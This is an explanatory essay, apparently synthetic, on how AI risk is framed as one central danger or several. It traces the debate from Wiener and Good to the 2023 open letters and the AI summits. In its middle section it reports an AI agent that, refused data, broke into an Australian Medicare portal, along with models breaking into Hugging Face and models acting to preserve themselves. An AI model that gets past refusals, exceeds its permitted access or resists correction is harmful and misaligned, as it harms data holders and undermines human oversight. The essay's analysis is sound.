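# One Central Danger or Several: How AI Risk Has Been Framed

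## What it means to see one danger or several

Few people who study artificial intelligence think it is harmless, but they disagree about how to describe the harm. Some think the one overriding danger is that humans will build very capable systems and then lose the power to correct or stop them. Others see several different dangers, including job loss, disinformation, weapons, concentrated power and loss of control. The two sides disagree partly about facts and forecasts and partly about emphasis, and they often do not say which.

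A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some of its features, and so suggests a cause and a remedy. For example, people who blame road deaths on careless drivers will want policing and fines, while people who blame badly built roads will want barriers and lower speed limits. Both groups may accept the same casualty figures, so calling a description a frame does not mean that it is false.

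The single-danger framing treats one danger, usually loss of control, as overriding and other harms as secondary. In August 2026, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had dismantled the team that judged whether its models had become too dangerous. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Tolga Bilge and Andrea Miotti (2026) of the campaign group ControlAI treat this as evidence that the world is unprepared for machines far more capable than people, which they see as the problem that matters most. The same news could also be read as a story about corporate governance.

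The multiple-risk framing presents AI risk as several dangers with different causes, victims and remedies. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) reject the assumption that an AI system acting outside its instructions is catastrophic in itself. They would rather name the specific things it might do, such as mounting cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons, and build a defence against each. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, is unusually open about how a way of framing AI also implies a remedy. They call the title phrase a description of AI, a prediction about it and a prescription for how to treat it, and they argue that keeping control of AI requires no drastic policy.

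### The basic types of risk

People who see one central danger and people who see several use the same five terms. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), separates the causes of AI risks from their severity, which clears up a good deal of confusion.

Misuse, loss of control and structural risk are causes. Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI as a tool, as when a criminal has a model write malicious software, and it can happen even when the AI works exactly as designed. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct or stop. The Center for Humane Technology notes in *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* that it can be local and reversible as well as systemic and permanent. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without any one malicious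 user or faulty system. For example, thousands of firms could each make a sensible decision to automate and together cause mass unemployment. Grey and Segerie, who call this kind of risk systemic, point out that responsibility then spreads over so many actors that the usual ways of holding someone to account stop working.

A risk is existential if it is severe enough to cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove would therefore count even if it killed no one. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of a tenth of the world's population from which humanity could still recover.

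The last of the five terms, present harms, is defined by timing and covers harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy loss and psychological injury. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists more than a thousand cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

Existential risk and loss of control can each occur without the other. A group that used AI to design a pathogen could cause an existential catastrophe even if the software did exactly what it was told. An agent that escapes its operators' control for an afternoon and deletes some files is a case of lost control, but not an existential threat. People often say "existential risk" when they mean loss of control, which builds the single-danger framing into the definition and makes it look truer than it is. Treating every loss of control as a distant speculation is also a mistake, because it conflates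 the same two terms. Grey and Segerie also expect most real cases to combine more than one cause.

### Four questions that run together

An argument over "one danger or several" is usually an argument over four separate questions:

- How many dangers does AI pose?
- Which of them is the worst?
- Which should get effort first?
- Which should people talk about in public?

The number of dangers depends partly on how one counts. A terrorist could start an epidemic with AI's help, or an uncontrolled AI system could start one. A hospital would count these as one danger, but a lawmaker would count them as two because different measures would prevent them.

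Judging which danger is worst requires a view on how likely each one is, how much harm it would do, and whether that harm would be permanent. Humanity cannot learn from a mistake that ends it. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers therefore want to prevent even improbable existential catastrophes, alongside work on current harms. Others accept this reasoning but dispute the probabilities.

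The worst danger may not be the best place to put more effort, because nobody may yet know how to reduce it, or an extra million dollars might do little to help. Priorities also depend on a person's role. A privacy commissioner who believes that extinction is the gravest risk of the century is still responsible for running a privacy office.

What to say in public about AI risk depends on what audiences already believe, what they find credible, and what moves them to act, none of which bears on how dangerous AI is.

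Answering one of these questions doesn't force an answer to the next. A legislator could count a dozen distinct dangers, think loss of control the worst of them, spend the session on a fraud bill because it can pass, and talk to voters about jobs. These positions are consistent, though an opponent could quote them selectively to make the legislator sound either alarmist or complacent.

Real positions are mixed in this way too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a columnist for the Los Angeles Times, in *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026), that current models act to preserve themselves at human expense and talk people into suicide. The first is a concern from the literature on loss of control, and the second is a present harm. His remedy for both is to treat AI as a product and let governments pause its release until there is decent assurance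 that it is safe. Kapoor and Narayanan see several dangers but single out cyberattacks as urgent now because agents can carry them out on their own.

### One breach, two readings

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal in steps, using tools such as a web browser. In June 2026, OpenAI was using an agent to research spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on emails and messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

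By 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, OpenAI's security team had documented an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare web portal. On 10 September the company emailed the responsible agency's inbox for tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI told Information Age that it had found no sign of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

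Those facts are largely undisputed. ControlAI wrote that an agent "went rogue", in a post that Common Dreams reproduced in *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026). *Hostile acts without intent*, which the researcher Cory Alpert wrote for the Lowy Institute, explains the idea behind the phrase. Had the intruder been Russian or Chinese, Australia would have assumed that somebody chose to attack, but as far as anyone knows, nobody chose this attack. The agent was refused while doing a harmless task, and it found a way past the refusal that no human had ordered. On this reading, the small scale of the damage is not reassuring, because it reflects what the portal happened to contain. A more capable system with the same tendency could do far worse if directed at something more important.

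The remedy that follows is to restrain the technology itself. Alpert connects such incidents with the calls from AI company heads for slower development, and asks for guardrails. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book that predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI, had gone further in July, after OpenAI models under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He told the Associated Press that the world should take the episode as a "warning shot" against making models smarter, and that holding back would probably require global cooperation. WTOP News ran the story as *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

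The Australian economist John Quiggin holds a company responsible for the Medicare breach. In *If a chatbot prompt like 'find Australian medicine statistics' results in a website breach* (2026), published on Crooked Timber, he recalls that when telephone outages left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number, everyone blamed the operators rather than their computers. *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026), a column in The Irish Times, uses the analogy of a bullet and a shooting to argue that responsibility lies with people, since people at OpenAI chose the task and designed the limits. In this framing, the central features are the missing safeguards, the months of silence and the ageing government website. Privacy is treated as a near miss, because the next poorly secured portal may hold medical histories.

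On this reading, people and institutions are responsible for the damage. Quiggin wants the user or the developer to pay for it, with each liable for the full amount where nobody can tell which of them was at fault. A researcher at an institute for existential risk can also turn to ordinary criminal law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that governments should first consider enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion, in a story that the Cyprus Mail carried as *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also called the breach a significant escalation.

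The breach falls short of the strict definition of loss of control, because OpenAI did not try and fail to stop the agent. By its own account, reported in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until August. Careful holders of the single-danger framing would therefore call it an early sign. The Institute for Security and Technology grades such signs in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 0 is normal operation, Level 1 covers warning behaviour seen only in research settings, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point the same way. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute put the agent incidents known before the Medicare disclosure at Level 2.

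The two readings have more in common than their slogans suggest. Quiggin concedes that no one can inspect a large model's hundreds of billions of parameters and work out why it did what it did, and calls faith in guardrails naive because an agent will treat a constraint as one more obstacle. ControlAI could say the same. But Quiggin concludes that companies facing real liability would remove risky abilities, such as logging in with passwords, from agents, and that there is no reason to fear an accidental nuclear war. The two sides mainly disagree about whether security, liability and technical controls can keep pace as agents become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing shortly before the Medicare news, judged that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in but that controlling more capable agents remains unsolved. The Medicare breach, in which an agent without its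 usual safeguards got into an old website, doesn't settle the disagreement because it is roughly what either side would have predicted.

### Why the choice matters

Lawmakers have to decide which cause of harm a law will address. After the Hugging Face incident, members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to build a single point from which to shut down their AI, according to the Los Angeles Times in *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). The bill assumes that an AI system might need to be stopped. California's AB 316 focuses instead on the defendant. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, in Common Dreams, explains that anyone sued over harm from AI they developed, modified or used cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still raise other defences.

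Governments can draw on both framings. In November 2026, Australia proposed an AI safety regulator, independent checks on models and rapid reporting of incidents, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reform, including a suggested offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The Home Affairs department ordered a search of government systems for weaknesses that agents might exploit, according to iTnews in *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. But the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation of OpenAI.

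The definition of AI safety also affects where money goes. In July 2026 Australian ministers published a list of "AI safety" priorities that included privacy law, workplace safety and surveillance pricing, which means using personal data to set prices. Henry Fraser, who researches technology law at Queensland University of Technology, objected that these were mostly old initiatives and didn't fit well under the heading of AI safety. The country's AI Safety Institute, which has to test models, advise ministers and coordinate across government, had A$29.9 million for four years. A budget of that kind belongs in technical testing if safety means keeping control of the most capable models, but consumer, privacy and workplace regulators also have a claim on safety money if it means everything on the ministers' list.

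The choice of words can affect public trust. After the Hugging Face incident, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained that the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" encourage groupthink about a system that was doing a task its makers had set (quoted in Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). Others suspect that frightening stories help AI companies raise money. But officials who describe each incident as a routine security lapse also risk losing that trust, because the public will remember the reassurance if a later incident does serious damage. Albanese tried to give both messages in November, saying that the breach's direct effects were minor and that the next breach could be worse elsewhere. He also warned that AI companies without "social licence", meaning public acceptance, would find little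 support in the community.

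## How the two framings developed before 2023

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned of several dangers from automatic machines before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". His work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War led to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. Bynum explains in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener soon began to write and lecture about how cybernetics would affect society. Both people who see one central danger in AI and people who see several can find their worries in his writing.

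### Wiener's several warnings

Weapons were the first concern. Wiener (1947) refused a request for information about controlled missiles in an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly.

His second worry was jobs. A large corporation had asked him whether it should go into automatic control equipment, in which a cheap, fast computer would read thermometers and photoelectric cells and drive the machinery. He turned the company down. In *Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he told the head of the American car workers' union that this equipment would lead to factories without employees. He thought the unemployment could only be disastrous with industry organized as it was. He expected a crisis in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war made labour scarce. He offered to back the union whether it wanted to make the machines itself and keep the profits for labour, or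 to suppress the idea.

Wiener added to the list of dangers in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published in 1950 and revised in 1954. He called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and reasoned that anyone who competes with slaves must accept the terms on which slaves work. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had suggested that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations, and Wiener thought this both imminent and dangerous. A French friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined a machine for governing whole populations. Wiener answered that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he feared that a person or a group would use it to increase their control over everyone else.

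The book also contains an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a machine pursue what people actually want. Wiener retold *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He argued that a machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions just as literally, while one that can learn is not bound to decide as its makers would have.

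Wiener was in effect using the multiple-risk framing, though he did not call it that. These dangers had different causes and victims, and he looked for a different remedy for each: a union policy for the factories, a scientist's refusal to help with the missiles, and a close examination of how the decision machines would act before anyone relied on them.

In 1950 Wiener had advised readers not to take too seriously the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had imagined machines conquering mankind. But Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, wrote that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer because machines had begun to learn. A checkers program could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play, and so, he argued, had escaped its programmer's complete control. He also argued that people can correct a machine only if they understand what it is doing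 in time, and a fast enough machine will have finished before they do. His examples were still practical. A bottle factory runs for maximum output until its owner is bankrupt, and a machine that has learned nuclear strategy from war games wins on points but the country does not survive.

Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that people had dismissed Wiener as an alarmist, and his forecast of unemployment did prove too high, at least for the rest of the century. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a first wave of automation put more than a million American factory workers out of work, but over the long run automation has not raised unemployment nearly as much as he predicted.

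### From Good to Bostrom

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea that later led people to treat one AI danger as more important than the rest. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

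Good was mostly hopeful. His paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good estimated the machine's value at a million times that, though he was unsure whether it would be positive or negative. He acknowledged the danger in his proviso that the machine be docile and in a remark that the human race might become redundant.

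Good added a mechanism that made all other problems secondary, because if one machine can solve any problem, their solutions depend on that machine. He expected the machines to create social problems, but thought they might also solve them, along with older problems caused by people and microbes. Six years earlier he had written that people would no longer need to work, which he treated as a by-product, while Wiener saw it as a calamity that called for a union policy. Unlike Wiener, Good did not ask who would own the machines.

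Gizmodo complained in an article on superintelligent machines that later writers who quote Good nearly always drop his hopeful first sentence and his condition about control. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* does end its quotation just before that condition, even though the institute's whole purpose was to satisfy it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's condition but denied that anyone could meet it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that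 the kind of machine Good described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge argued that nobody could contain a superhumanly intelligent machine. If it thought a million times faster than the people confining it, it would eventually give them helpful advice that also allowed it to escape. Strict built-in rules would make the machine less capable, so competitors would build one without them. Laws against the technology would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He thought human extinction was possible, and might not be the worst outcome. The paper still mentions unemployment, but as a "symptom" that the great change is approaching rather than a separate problem that needs its own policy.

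The forecast alone did not produce the single-danger framing. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected the same singularity and looked forward to it, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of work on existential risk from AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, at first looked forward to it too. According to Burden and colleagues, he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and the institute only later turned to the dangers. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* asked how to design a mind more capable than ours so that it would be benevolent. This turned Good's proviso into a research problem, and the institute employed people to work on it. By 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim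 as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Wiener had compared automatic machines with the lumber trade, the mines and the Great Depression. Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) instead appeared in a volume on global catastrophes that also covered asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. A reader who groups AI with asteroids will ask whether it could kill everyone and will hardly think about unemployment.

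One of that volume's editors, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, then made the ranking explicit. When his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted him calling the prospect "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". Oxford University Press's chapter list for the book covers paths to superintelligence, the "control problem" and the question of what values a machine should acquire. None of the thirteen chapter titles mentions discrimination, surveillance or jobs, though the book does discuss wages in a world already full of intelligent machines. Bostrom gave the concern a systematic argument and, above all, brought it an audience. Burden and colleagues note that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and describe it as a rallying point for researchers and funding.

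### The other line: lists of social harms

Computer ethics became an academic subject in the 1970s and 1980s and took up Wiener's other questions, about work, privacy and responsibility. Its writers studied computers already in use. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), for example, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined airline-owned booking systems that tended to list their owners' flights first. They sorted bias by its source: attitudes already present in society, technical choices, and use in settings the designers had not foreseen.

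Machine learning made such cases more common and easier to measure. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The software's maker replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both statements could be true, and mathematicians soon showed that an imperfect score cannot meet both standards of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph and reported error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for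 lighter-skinned men.

Unlike Good's argument, an audit of this kind can identify a victim and a vendor and give a number. It also produces a separate finding for each system. As findings accumulated, companies, governments and churches published statements of principle, which almost inevitably took the form of lists. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 such documents in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), most of them only a few years old. The most common themes were transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. Two academic conferences, one on AI, ethics and society and the other on fairness, accountability and transparency, first met in February 2018.

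The second of these published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in 2021. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues asked whether language models, programs that learn to continue a text, could be too big. They pointed to the energy that training consumes and the cost that shuts out poorer researchers. They argued that text scraped from the internet over-represents some people's views and repeats abuse of others, and that such large collections cannot be documented. They also argued that readers assume a mind meant something by fluent text, which helps anyone who wants to produce propaganda in bulk. They recommended choosing and documenting the data, and weighing the energy use and expense before building a model. Their argument does not involve a takeover by machines. The paper became famous partly because Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over it. She said the company had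 fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

### A letter that held both together

The two framings had appeared together in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter on AI that thousands of people eventually signed. The letter came with a list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The list's short-term part covers lost jobs, inequality, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability for self-driving cars. Its long-term part covers machines that might exceed human abilities, and cites Good's intelligence explosion.

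Four technical problems connect the document's parts: checking that a system meets its specification, that the specification was the right one, that outsiders cannot tamper with the system, and that people can still correct it once it is running. The document raises them for the software of 2015 and again for far more capable machines. On this account, the safety of a self-driving car and the control of a superintelligence are one subject at two levels of difficulty, so nobody has to choose between them.

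Much of that breadth was lost as news of the letter spread. GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a commentary from the same month, describes a recent statement by leading thinkers and executives that was almost certainly this letter. It says they wanted the world to slow down and guard against a race of machines that would no longer need us. The letter had called for more research, not a slowdown.

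### "Near-term" and "long-term"

In the research priorities, short-term and long-term were headings for two parts of one programme. Within a few years people were using almost the same words for two camps. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) traces how this happened. In a 2017 career guide, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society was then grappling with, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or mainly, with much more advanced AI. In 2018 Seth Baum described two factions, "presentists" and "futurists", who disagreed about which problems deserved attention. By then some on one side were calling the other's concerns a distraction, and some on the other side replied that their own problem was far bigger than any other.

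The labels led people to misread each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

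They propose replacing the single contrast with four, each a matter of degree. Police use of face recognition shows how the four can vary independently.

| Dimension | What it separates | Police face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's systems from much more advanced ones | Today's systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects from effects far in the future | A wrongful arrest this week; less willingness to protest a generation from now |
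| Certainty | Well-understood problems from speculative ones | Mistaken matches are well known; the effect on political freedom is a conjecture |
| Extremity | Harm at any scale from very large harm | One person in a cell; at worst, a government that nobody can remove |

The technology is near-term in the first row. In the other three it ranges from near to far, and a "near-term" label hides the far end. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that nobody studies the lasting effects of ordinary systems, because one group looks at the present and the other at future machines. They place their own research in that gap. Both worked at institutes known for an interest in the far future, so they were partly criticizing their own community.

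The scheme does not settle the disagreement, as they acknowledge. People would still disagree about how fast AI will improve, and about whether those alive now, or the worst off, have a special claim on our help. The scheme also leaves out what causes the harm. A person could rank a future dictatorship equipped with AI above every other danger and not worry about disobedient machines at all. The "long-term" side included people who studied arms races and the balance of power between states, so taking the long-term view never quite meant focusing on a single danger. The labels also dated quickly. The 2026 Medicare breach would have sounded like a long-term concern in 2020.

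### Which came first

The fear that machines will take over is older than computers. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) starts in 1863, when Butler predicted that machines would rule the world and called for all of them to be destroyed. His warning fits the single-danger framing because he described one danger and proposed one remedy for it. Wiener thought Butler was speaking figuratively, since nobody in Butler's time could have understood how automata behave.

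Among people who worked with actual computers, by contrast, the framing of several dangers came first. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing in 1951 on the "new danger" that a machine might think more intelligently than we do. Turing wrote that even if people could keep such machines subservient by switching them off at the right moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. Turing did not rank this danger above others, and Wiener had by then published on missiles, unemployment and political control. The claim that this danger outranks the rest came decades later, and its clearest early statements are Vinge's and Bostrom's.

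Even the writers on Muehlhauser's timeline had more than one danger in mind. In 1966, Cade expected that rival states would hand their decisions to machines for fear of falling behind, and that the world would end up under a single dictatorship. In 1988, Hans Moravec granted that intelligent machines threatened human existence but still wanted to develop them quickly, because a more capable civilization would have a better chance against plagues and asteroids. The timeline omits Wiener, the central figure in Bynum's account of the ethics of automation. Histories that leave out this shared predecessor make the two framings look more separate than they were.

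The single-danger framing was therefore one strand among several, and it became distinct by narrowing a wider set of worries. Turing and Good wrote before computer ethics was a field, so people are wrong to complain that talk of extinction arrived late and pushed aside an established concern with social harm. It is also wrong to think that lists of social harms diluted an original concern with survival, because Wiener was already writing to the car workers in 1949.

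## How public debate has presented AI risk since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months the debate over AI risk had spread from institutes and conferences to newspapers and parliaments. Two open letters did much to shape the debate. The first, published in March 2023, listed several dangers and called for a pause. The second, published that May, was a single sentence that named only the danger of extinction and called for no particular policy.

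### Two letters in one spring

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter of 2015, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asks whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of their civilization. It proposes equally varied remedies, including new regulators, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. One footnote cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

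The letter appears to use the multiple-risk framing, although it leaves out discrimination, surveillance and weapons. But its main demand fits the single-danger framing better, because a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have addressed propaganda or job losses from GPT-4 itself, which was already on sale. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose paper the footnote cites, were among the researchers who objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

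On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not list other harms, explain how AI would kill everyone, or propose a policy.

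The organizers kept the statement short on purpose. In the preamble, they acknowledge "a broad spectrum" of urgent risks and explain that a succinct text should make it easier to voice concern about the most severe ones and let worried experts see how many others share the worry. A longer list of risks would have given each expert more to disagree with.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement covers misuse as well as loss of control, because extinction is a degree of harm rather than a cause. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wrote to CBS of "numerous pathways" to harm on a very large scale and included bioweapons among them. In the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks,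 and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well. His own view was therefore broader than the statement he organized, but people who read only the statement could not have known this. The press release's headline also made a stronger claim than the statement. It described a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had only put the two on one list of priorities.

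Organizations also used more than one framing. In an October 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, asked for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

### How politicians used the sentence

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She proposed a global AI panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). Much of what she said about technology concerned other dangers. CEPIS's *Misinformation, Risks of AI, and Privacy Highlighted* picks out disinformation, harmful content and threats to personal data, and quotes her calling the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, a blueprint for the whole world. That law bans some uses of AI, such as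 scoring citizens on their behaviour, and sets requirements for others, such as sorting job applications. Von der Leyen thus used the extinction warning to support a law built on the multiple-risk framing.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the same sentence in October 2023, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. He added that people need not lose sleep over the risk, and also spoke of weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, was in London for the summit and asked whether it is not existential for an old man when he loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Sunak had kept the usual meaning of "existential" while playing down the probability. Harris extended the word to present harms, which made them sound more urgent but blurred the difference between a disaster for one person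 and a disaster for everyone.

In *AI going rogue?*, a critical review of academic writing on existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) treat von der Leyen's speech as a sign that catastrophic stories about AI now shape policy. They also point to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They find its framing distinctly alarmist because it dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But the harms it defined included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so although the bill grew out of the extinction warning, much of it dealt with misuse.

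Their account of Washington is now out of date. They say that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and in September 2026 President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

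### Two camps in the press

Much of the coverage in 2023 described a conflict between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried that it could eventually cause human extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call this a caricature. They think newspapers and social media have overstated the conflict, and they fear it will become real if people start to behave as the caricature describes.

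Public debate about AI risk since 2023 has featured two stereotyped camps, capitalised here as Ethics and Alignment to mark them as stereotypes. In the Ethics stereotype, people trace AI's harms to society and dismiss talk of very powerful AI as hype. In the Alignment stereotype, people see a technical problem and care mainly about extinction. Real people disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, and many hold combinations of views that match neither stereotype. Security specialists, open-source developers, enthusiasts for faster progress and people outside the rich countries fit neither camp. Both the political left and right include people who fear uncontrollable AI and people who are sceptical of that fear.

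Critics of the usual labels argue that they make matters worse. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem, they say, suggests that it will soon go away, and using "safety" only for extinction risks suggests that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people it harms.

Bristow and colleagues argue from examples and published statements. They did not count how many people held each view, and they knew of no comprehensive map of those views. They also concede that one disagreement contributes to many of the others. People close to the Alignment stereotype expect that someone will eventually build agents that nobody can control, while people close to the Ethics stereotype think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects what each side thinks about urgency, money and regulation, so one question can matter more than the rest even if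 there are many more than two camps.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund, analysed 5,846 English-language news articles from the twelve months around ChatGPT's release. It used frame semantics, a linguistic method that sorts sentences by the kind of situation they describe and who plays which part in it. Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the release. Journalists wrote more about experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger.

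Their figures support the impression that the tone darkened, but they do not show whether reporters presented one danger or several, because a frame in linguistics differs from a framing of AI risk. The period studied also ends around the time of the extinction statement, too early to measure the statement's effect on the press.

### The summits move from danger to opportunity

Governments have met at four AI summits since 2023. The organizers dropped the word "safety" from the title after the first, and the agreed texts changed too.

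| Summit | Main emphasis | Loss of control in the agreed texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of the most capable models | Named, along with misuse |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Named by ministers: models that evade human oversight or copy themselves |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Access, work, sustainability, competition | Not named |
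| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, skills, growth, energy efficiency | Not named |

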